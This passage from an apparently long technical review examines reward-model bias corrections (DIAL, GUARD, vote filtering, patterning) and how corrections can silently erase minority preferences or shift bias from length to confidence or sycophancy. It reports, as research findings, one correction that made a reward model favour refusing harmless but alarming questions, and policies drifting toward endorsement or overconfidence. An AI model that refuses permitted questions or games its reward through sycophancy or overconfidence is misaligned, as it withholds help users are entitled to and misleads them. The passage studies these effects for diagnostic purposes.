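Matching embeddings can even remove a feature that is equally valued in both domains. Suppose that 40% of answers to legal questions cite a source, compared with 2% of answers to everyday questions, and that a citation moves the embedding by a distance $s$ in a direction of its own. This alone creates a Wasserstein distance of $0.38s$ between the domains. The model can reduce it by making $s$ smaller, so that the embedding records citations less clearly. The penalty of Arjovsky and colleagues would allow the feature if it had the same effect on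 the labels in both domains, however unevenly it occurred. DIAL's preference loss counteracts the removal when citations help to predict the source labels, so the outcome depends on how the developer balances that loss against the matching of embeddings.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on four kinds of transfer, using a base model with 2 billion parameters. The last column shows results for a model trained on labels from the target domain, which DIAL never receives.

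| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal to informal writing | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled examples to a full safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short arguments to full essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The improvements in the first three rows are good evidence that DIAL helps when the domains share the same preferences. In the language test, for example, DIAL did about as well as a model trained on target labels.

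But these tests could hardly have revealed a lost preference. The Korean, Thai and Chinese data were machine translations of posts from three English-language Reddit forums, with the original votes attached. Korean readers might have different preferences from English-speaking Reddit users, but the data included no votes from Korean readers. For the second test, a language model rewrote posts from the same forums in a formal style. The third test took its ten labelled examples from the same dataset as its target.

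In the essay test, the scoring standards could differ because people had scored short fragments of arguments in the source and whole essays in the target. DIAL remained far behind the model with target labels, and another baseline had a slightly higher rank correlation than DIAL. Wu and Choudhury suggest that the two tasks were too different to align well. Part of the difference might be in what the graders valued, but the experiment can't separate this from the difficulty of judging longer texts.

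The results are broken down by forum and language, which is more detail than most studies offer, but not by voter. The main comparisons report accuracy only on the target domain, so they wouldn't show whether matching the domains had weakened a preference specific to the source.

DIAL has one clear success against a shortcut that nobody named. The researchers gave the reward model lists of five foods, four from one category and one from another, and trained it to pick the odd one out. A model trained only on lists with four fruits could succeed by learning to pick whatever wasn't a fruit, and such models often did no better than guessing on other categories. DIAL learned the intended rule from unlabelled lists. Wu and Choudhury warn that it could still keep the shortcut by matching fruits in one domain with vegetables in the other.

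### Scores that don't depend on a category

*GUARD* (2025), a workshop paper, trains a reward model to minimise the mutual information between its scores and sensitive categories, such as types of harm that experts have defined. Like DIAL, it uses an adversarial game. The developer has to supply the categories, so GUARD is closer to a named correction than a bottleneck is, and resembles Li and colleagues' method, which targets a listed attribute. But the developer doesn't specify which features of an answer should stop affecting the score, so training could still remove valued features by accident.

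The paper reports nearly neutral scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two benchmarks for social stereotypes. It also reports that disparities are smaller after reinforcement learning on HH-RLHF and that the method scales to 19 categories in PKU-SafeRLHF. Neutrality is a sensible goal for stereotypes, since few people would, on reflection, defend rewarding them.

With types of harm, the effect depends on whether the category belongs to the prompt or to the answer. If every answer to a prompt has the same category, average scores can be equalized across categories without changing how the model ranks those answers. But if one answer contains a mild insult and the other reveals somebody's home address, most people would consider the second worse. A reward model whose scores had the same distribution for insults and privacy violations couldn't consistently score privacy violations lower, even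 if nearly every annotator considered them worse.

Smaller disparities between harm categories therefore don't show whether people's preferences survived. Testing that would require comparing groups of people. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) audited reward models this way and found significant discrepancies between demographic groups. Their audit concerns fairness and doesn't isolate what a generic prior adds to the problem, but it shows that this kind of comparison is feasible.

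The theory of Ng and colleagues uses differences between people and excludes any preference that only some labellers hold. But their experiments test a different version of the method, in which the developer names the spurious feature.

The version with a named feature worked fairly well. With a planted phrase of agreement, its accuracy in the worst test condition was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. In a test on shoe reviews with a planted link between topic and sentiment, the figures were 60% and 31%. Random scores achieved 49% in both tests. These results support the correction for a named feature, but they provide no evidence about how much minority preference the version without one would remove in practice.

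### Keeping only the votes that another model shares

Developers can also enforce agreement by deleting data. Wang and colleagues initially assumed that forum votes were noisy, so they tried keeping only the pairs on which an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the voters. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on the full and the filtered data. All figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

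| Training data | Chatbot Arena votes | Questions with checkable answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, all pairs | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 62.9 | 76.1 | 85.4 | 74.4 |
| StackExchange, all pairs | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| StackExchange, filtered | 63.5 | 64.1 | 76.3 | 84.9 | 73.5 |

The filter helped a lot on data from Quora but made little difference on data from StackExchange, except on questions with checkable answers. Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to StackExchange's stricter quality control. That explanation is plausible and lends some support to the view that much of what a generic rule discards is noise.

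Another possible explanation for the gain on Quora is that the smaller model learned to imitate the large reward model. Every pair that passes the filter has the label the large model would have given it, so the human votes only affect which pairs the smaller model trains on. Training on all the Quora pairs with the large model's labels might have produced the same gain without discarding any. Imitation alone can't fully explain the gain, though, because the large model scored only 72.3% on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, while the model trained on filtered Quora data scored 76.1%.

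Wang and colleagues also trained models on the pairs the filter had rejected. These models were right on only 16% to 20% of RewardBench pairs. Reversing their predictions would raise accuracy to 80% to 84%, close to the 84% to 86% for models trained on accepted pairs. The researchers conclude that developers should treat apparent contradictions in forum data as genuine preferences rather than noise, and argue against filtering.

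However, the result would be the same if voters had flipped coins. The filter would still have rejected exactly those pairs in which the coin contradicted the large model. A model trained on them would learn the opposite of the large model's preferences and do badly on any benchmark where the large model does well. The experiment therefore shows that the filter makes the data conform to the large model's judgements, but not whether the rejected votes reflected taste, error or chance.

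If a minority taste is present, this kind of filter can make pooling loss worse. In the earlier example, 80% of annotators prefer the long answer about sleep and 20% prefer the short one. Suppose the filtering model always scores the long answer higher. The filter then deletes every choice by the minority, and those choices were all that limited the reward for length. Because the long answer always wins in the remaining data, the Bradley-Terry loss is no longer lowest at a lead of 1.39 and keeps falling as the lead grows.

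Forum votes are already totals, so the preferences of a minority within a forum are lost before any filter applies. The filter can still remove a preference that prevails in a whole community but conflicts with the large model. For example, StackExchange users might prefer a terse correction to a friendly explanation.

A developer could instead require agreement among voters by dropping pairs decided by one or two votes. Wang and colleagues' results suggest this would achieve little. A model trained on StackExchange pairs with a margin of one or two votes was right on 63.1% of Chatbot Arena pairs, against 62.5% for a model trained on pairs with a margin of at least 11. The model trained on narrow margins did worse on RewardBench (79.9% against 85.2%) but better on RM-Bench (75.2% against 71.1%). A narrow margin may mean that few people voted, not that they disagreed, since most answers on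 the site receive fewer than ten upvotes.

Wang and colleagues compared models trained only on mathematics, only on programming or only on the remaining forums. The models had similar scores, from which the researchers infer that users of the same site have consistent preferences across subjects. But they tested all three models on the same general benchmarks, where a preference specific to mathematicians would hardly matter. They also didn't report the filter's effect by topic or type of voter, so its gains on Quora could have occurred with or without the loss of a genuine preference.

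## Whether a loss can be detected after it has happened

Developers usually judge a correction by comparing a reward model's average accuracy before and after it. This average barely changes when accuracy falls for only a few people. Suppose a reward model predicts everyone's choices with 70% accuracy, and a correction lowers this to 50% for a group that supplies 5% of the preference pairs. The model now predicts that group's choices no better than a coin toss, but its overall accuracy has only fallen to 69%.

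### How many pairs a test needs

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the accuracies before and after the correction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about

$$n = 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

pairs for each model, if the two samples are independent. For the overall fall of one point, that is about 33,000 pairs per model. For the fall within the group, it is about 90. A random sample of 1,800 pairs would contain roughly 90 from the group, so knowing who belongs to it is worth far more than extra data. If the correction had instead harmed a quality that matters in 0.2% of pairs, such as a drug-interaction warning, the overall test would need about 21 million pairs per model. The targeted test would still need 90.

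Testing both models on the same pairs helps because only the pairs they disagree on give information about the difference between them. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, the overall test needs about 7,800 pairs.

Random variation between training runs also limits how small a loss a developer can detect, however large the test set is. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained the same uncorrected reward model with five random seeds, and its overall accuracy on RM-Bench had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. With that much variation, a developer would have to train about nine models with the correction and nine without it to detect a one-point fall reliably.

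Even if a correction made the reward model wrong on every one of the group's pairs, overall accuracy would fall by only 3.5 points. Few developers would investigate such a small fall.

### Different outcomes with identical test scores

Developers test a reward model on an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and answers, but users see the answers that the trained policy writes. A larger test set doesn't help if its answers are unlike the policy's. *Reward Bias Substitution* therefore classifies a correction by comparing a policy trained with the original reward model to one trained with the corrected model. The classification depends on whether the average true reward (what people value) rose or fell, and on whether the policy's use of any other spurious feature changed.

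| Change in true reward | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| None | Silent non-operation | Neutral bias substitution |
| Fall | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

"Overcorrection" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. It excludes a policy that lost valued detail and also became overconfident, which would count as harmful substitution.

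The researchers add a category for corrections whose outcome depends on which audit distribution the developer used to estimate the bias. That choice can matter a lot. They cite Findeis and colleagues (2025), who found that a rule to prefer neutrality over information matched 58.0% of the relevant human labels in PRISM but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena.

Overcorrection can come from subtracting too much, which the researchers call scale overshoot, or from removing a part of the feature that people value, which they call target misspecification. Weakening the correction fixes the first problem but generally not the second.

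In the earlier example, suppose thoroughness ($T$) and padding ($P$) vary equally and the reward model scores answers by $T + 0.2P$. Subtracting 0.2 points per unit of length leaves $0.8T$, which ranks answers perfectly. Removing the whole correlation with length means subtracting 0.6 points per unit, which leaves $0.4T - 0.4P$. A developer could repair this by making the correction a third as strong. But if the reward model had been perfect to begin with, a length correction of any strength would make its ranking worse. To find out whether a correction is too strong or shouldn't be made at all, developers can apply it at several strengths and see whether the true reward ever rises.

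That test requires training or sampling from policies, and the paper's Theorem 3.9 shows why scores on the audit distribution can't replace it. The optimised policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. Rewarding length therefore also raises every quality that tends to accompany length in the starting model's answers, and removing the reward for length lowers those qualities again.

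A small version of the argument uses three features: length, expressed confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model adds all three, and the correction removes length. If the features are normally distributed with a variance of 1 among the starting model's answers, and $\beta = 1$, removing length changes the policy's average quality and average confidence by minus each feature's correlation with length. The table shows four possible starting models.

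| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The audit answers, the reward model and the correction are the same in all four rows, so every score a developer could compute from them is the same too, including ranking accuracy and correlation with length. Knowing the true reward of every audit answer wouldn't help the developer tell the rows apart either.

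The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Audit scores could still be a useful guide in practice, though the researchers cite a 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy. The researchers state the theorem for corrections that target one feature, but the argument uses only the scores before and after the change, so it also applies to a bottleneck or an invariance penalty that removes the same term.

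Tests of ranking accuracy also don't measure the size of the gaps between scores. If a correction halves all the scores, the rankings stay the same, but the policy moves less far from its starting point, as if $\beta$ had doubled. A developer might then mistake weaker training for a lost preference, or the reverse.

### What measuring the policy adds

By Theorem 3.10, a developer can distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection by measuring the true reward and every listed spurious feature in the answers of both policies. This is nearly true by definition, since those same quantities define the four classes, but the theorem is useful for deciding what to measure.

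The remedy needs a stated list of spurious features, and the researchers acknowledge that it can only rule out substitution among the features on that list. A developer who relies on a generic prior has no such list, because the prior is meant to make writing one unnecessary.

Partly genuine features don't fit the list well either. The paper defines features as either spurious or relevant, and generally counts a feature like length as relevant if it carries some value. Under these definitions, a policy that shifted towards the worthless part of such a feature wouldn't count as having substituted one bias for another.

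The true reward is an average over everyone, which is a more serious gap for minority preferences. If a correction makes answers 0.1 points better for 95% of users and 1 point worse for the other 5%, the average rises by 0.045 points. The correction would count as a successful mitigation if no other spurious feature moved, even if it had erased everything the 5% cared about.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also reports a training experiment in which measuring the policy revealed harm. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each penalty. The table compares the results for no penalty and the 8-point penalty.

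| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who had checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked and did no harm.

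The researchers class this as harmful substitution, in which the pressure moved from length to confidence. If they hadn't measured confidence, the same run would have counted as overcorrection. The fall in accuracy also may not have come from the rise in confidence. The shorter answers may have left out reasoning or qualifications that had helped the model to answer correctly, in which case the penalty removed something valuable as well as shifting the bias.

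Length is also linked to sycophancy. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged the writer of each post to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore encourage endorsement, although the training run showed no significant change in sycophancy.

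### Published corrections tested again

The researchers then tested two published length corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one. The first correction, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval prompts, with all the answers pooled, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

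The results were much worse within each prompt, where selection takes place. All four newer reward models ended up with negative correlations, three of them larger in magnitude than the original ones. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, all five models ended up with positive correlations. Length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates fell below the baseline for two reward models and rose for two others, while GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one. Two of the drops in quality were larger than the margin for noise. The researchers couldn't say whether these drops were overcorrection or substitution because they hadn't measured the other features.

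*One Bias After Another* describes the second correction, which removes a direction from the model's activations. It improved quality for four of the five reward models. Two researchers were lead authors on one of these papers and co-authors on the other, so an independent comparison of the two corrections would be useful.

The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to certify success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though in two of those the drop appeared only in the new tests. Another 12 reported that the policy had improved but didn't track other spurious features, although the theorem requires it. The remaining 13 didn't measure any change in the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

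The 12 reported improvements are good evidence that the corrections raised average quality in those experiments. But average quality can rise while a small group loses, so the survey gives developers little reason to think that anyone would have noticed such a loss.

### A loss that researchers found and traced

Wang and colleagues give a rare example of a correction whose side effect they could trace to particular training pairs. Their method, patterning, changes how much each pair counts in training. It needs a benchmark that exposes the bias, though it doesn't specify a feature directly.

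RM-Bench presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted on the easy split, the incorrect answer is on the hard split, and the two match in style on the normal split. A reward model that relies on style does well on the easy split and badly on the hard one.

For each of 74,508 training pairs, Wang and colleagues estimated how the loss on each split would change if the pair had slightly more weight. They sampled many small variations of the trained model and computed

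$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_j - L\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ is the loss on pair $j$ and $L$ is the average loss on the training data. If the variations that do better on a pair also tend to do better on a split, giving the pair more weight should help on that split. The weights are then

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j,$$

where $d\mu$ lists the desired changes in loss, $\chi^{\dagger}$ converts them into weights for the pairs, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They asked for a higher loss on the easy split and a lower one on the other two. About 5% of pairs came out with negative weights, and for these they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

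They retrained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on the reweighted data with five seeds. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell by only 0.4 points, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4. The table gives the changes in percentage points by split. Its last two rows cover harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is to answer.

| Questions | Easy | Normal | Hard |
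|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Chat | −25.0 | +1.1 | +36.0 |
| Harmless but alarming | −44.1 | −16.8 | +14.2 |
| Harmless but alarming, after the repair described below | −13.3 | −4.5 | +17.9 |

As with the length corrections, a fall in accuracy on the easy split may only mean that the model stopped using a shortcut. The normal split is more informative because style can't help there. For chat questions, accuracy on the normal split rose slightly, so the large fall on the easy split probably comes from losing the shortcut. For the harmless but alarming questions, accuracy on the normal split fell from 92.2% to 75.4%, so the reward model had become less likely to favour answering them.

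Averaged over the three splits, accuracy on the harmless but alarming questions fell by about 16 points, which alone would lower the overall score by about 1.4 points. Gains elsewhere offset most of that, so the loss was hard to see in the overall score.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues searched the training data for refusals and found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was more than twice as long. These pairs made up less than 3% of the data. The method had reversed the labels of 27% of these pairs, and their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. Pairs with a similar difference in length but no rejected refusal had an average weight of 0.56, so length explains more than half of the reduction in weight, but not all.

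The researchers then set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1 and trained again. This removed about two thirds of the loss on the harmless but alarming questions. The overall gain on the hard split was 14.6 points instead of 14.2, and the drop on RewardBench 2 stayed at 1.4. Most of the loss therefore wasn't necessary for reducing the bias.

Nearly all of these pairs came from WildGuard, a safety dataset that supplied 9% of the training data. The correction treated annotators' preference for a long answer over a short refusal as length bias, although they had good reason for it. A generic prior could cause the same error with any preference found mainly in one source.

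A second target, which set goals for 15 combinations of subject and split, nearly eliminated the loss on the easy split of these questions. It also reduced the gain on the hard split to 10.2 points and increased the loss on RewardBench 2 to 4.3 points. Repairing the known loss on the easy split may have caused another that the researchers couldn't locate.

In a single run, a comparison model trained with weights based only on length was more accurate on the hard split (72.0%) than on the easy split (46.3%), a clear sign of reversed bias.

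The loss could be detected here because the benchmark had a category for harmless but alarming questions and a simple search could find refusals. No standard benchmark has a category for people who prefer prose to lists. Tracing the loss to particular pairs was possible because each pair had its own weight. A bottleneck or complexity penalty doesn't assign these weights, so a developer would have to estimate each pair's influence separately. For this model, that took about 2,000 hours of computation on Nvidia's B200 chips.

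### How a loss can hide itself

Developers often collect new preference pairs from the current policy's answers. If the policy has stopped producing a quality, both answers in nearly every new pair will lack it. A dataset can measure a preference only for something that differs between the paired answers.

Suppose 20% of a policy's answers to questions about medicines contain a warning about drug interactions. Then exactly one answer contains the warning in 32% of pairs. If people choose that answer 60% of the time, a developer needs about 194 such pairs, or about 600 pairs in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

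Now suppose a correction leaves the reward model with a half-point penalty for the warning, perhaps because the warning adds words. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimised policy multiplies the odds of including the warning by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, so the share of answers with a warning falls from 20% to 0.17%. Detecting the same preference would then take about 58,000 pairs.

A developer who collected 5,000 new pairs would find no sign that people want the warning, and might conclude that the correction had done no harm. A reward model trained on those pairs would learn almost nothing about warnings. Any reward it still gave them would have to come from its pretraining or older preference data.

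A quality that a policy has lost could look spurious. *Reward Bias Substitution* defines a feature as spurious on an audit distribution if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it, given the prompt and all the other features. A feature that never varies independently meets this condition trivially, however much people value it. The researchers exclude this case by assuming that every feature can vary while the others stay fixed. The assumption is reasonable for a theorem, but a policy that has stopped writing warnings would violate it.

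The loss can sometimes be detected. If the correction removes the reward for warnings but doesn't penalize them, the policy may keep writing them about as often as its starting model, and new comparison pairs will still reveal the preference for them. Users may also complain, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. But they are unlikely to report a missing warning about a drug interaction, because they probably don't know they should have received one.

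### Checks that developers can run

The simplest precaution is to keep an uncorrected reward model trained on the same data, because without that baseline a loss cannot be attributed to the correction. Comparing the two models does not detect pooling loss or anything that ordinary training had already discarded.

Developers can then read the pairs on which the two models disagree. Suppose the models disagree on 5% of pairs by chance, and the correction makes them disagree on another 20% of the pairs from the group in the opening example. That group supplies 5% of all pairs but about 21% of the disagreements, so developers could notice a pattern after reading a hundred of them. Comparing two uncorrected models trained with different seeds shows how much disagreement to expect from chance.

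This check can reveal a loss that nobody predicted, so it is well suited to generic priors. It misses qualities that don't vary in the test pairs. It also misses changes that shrink the gap between two scores without reversing their order, so it helps to look at the largest changes in the gaps too. A reader who doesn't share the minority's taste may fail to recognise it in the examples.

A developer that keeps annotators' identities, under pseudonyms if necessary, can test for losses by group. It can also check whether a person's taste reappears in their held-out choices, which helps to separate taste from noise. Testing many groups requires more data, because some will seem to have lost out by chance. With 20 groups and a suitably stricter significance level, detecting a fall from 70% to 50% takes about 170 pairs per group for each model instead of 90, still far fewer than the 33,000 needed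 for the overall score.

Annotator identities matter even among experts. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses with a shared rubric. They agreed very little, with an intraclass correlation between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. Interviews traced the differences to incompatible clinical frameworks. In another dataset of expert preferences, the published labels leave out the estimated differences between annotators, so users of the labels cannot recover them.

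Tests that break results down by group miss losses that affect people the developer never recruited or preferences that cut across the recorded groups. For example, some people of every age and country might strongly prefer prose.

None of these checks shows what a policy will do. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing the corrected reward model with best-of-N selection or a short training run, using at least two starting models from different families, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Running the same test with the uncorrected reward model would show which qualities became rarer after the correction. Developers should also ask people from different groups to compare the two sets of answers, since average quality can rise while the answers get worse for a minority. Best-of-N selection takes little compute, but it can only choose among answers that the starting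 model already writes, so it may understate the effects of longer training.

A loss can be hard to detect once the policy stops producing answers that vary in the lost quality. A developer can preserve that variation by keeping old answers that contain valued qualities, or by adding those qualities to new answers, and can then ask people to judge the answers again after each round of training. This collection covers only the qualities that somebody thought to save, and a generic prior may remove others.
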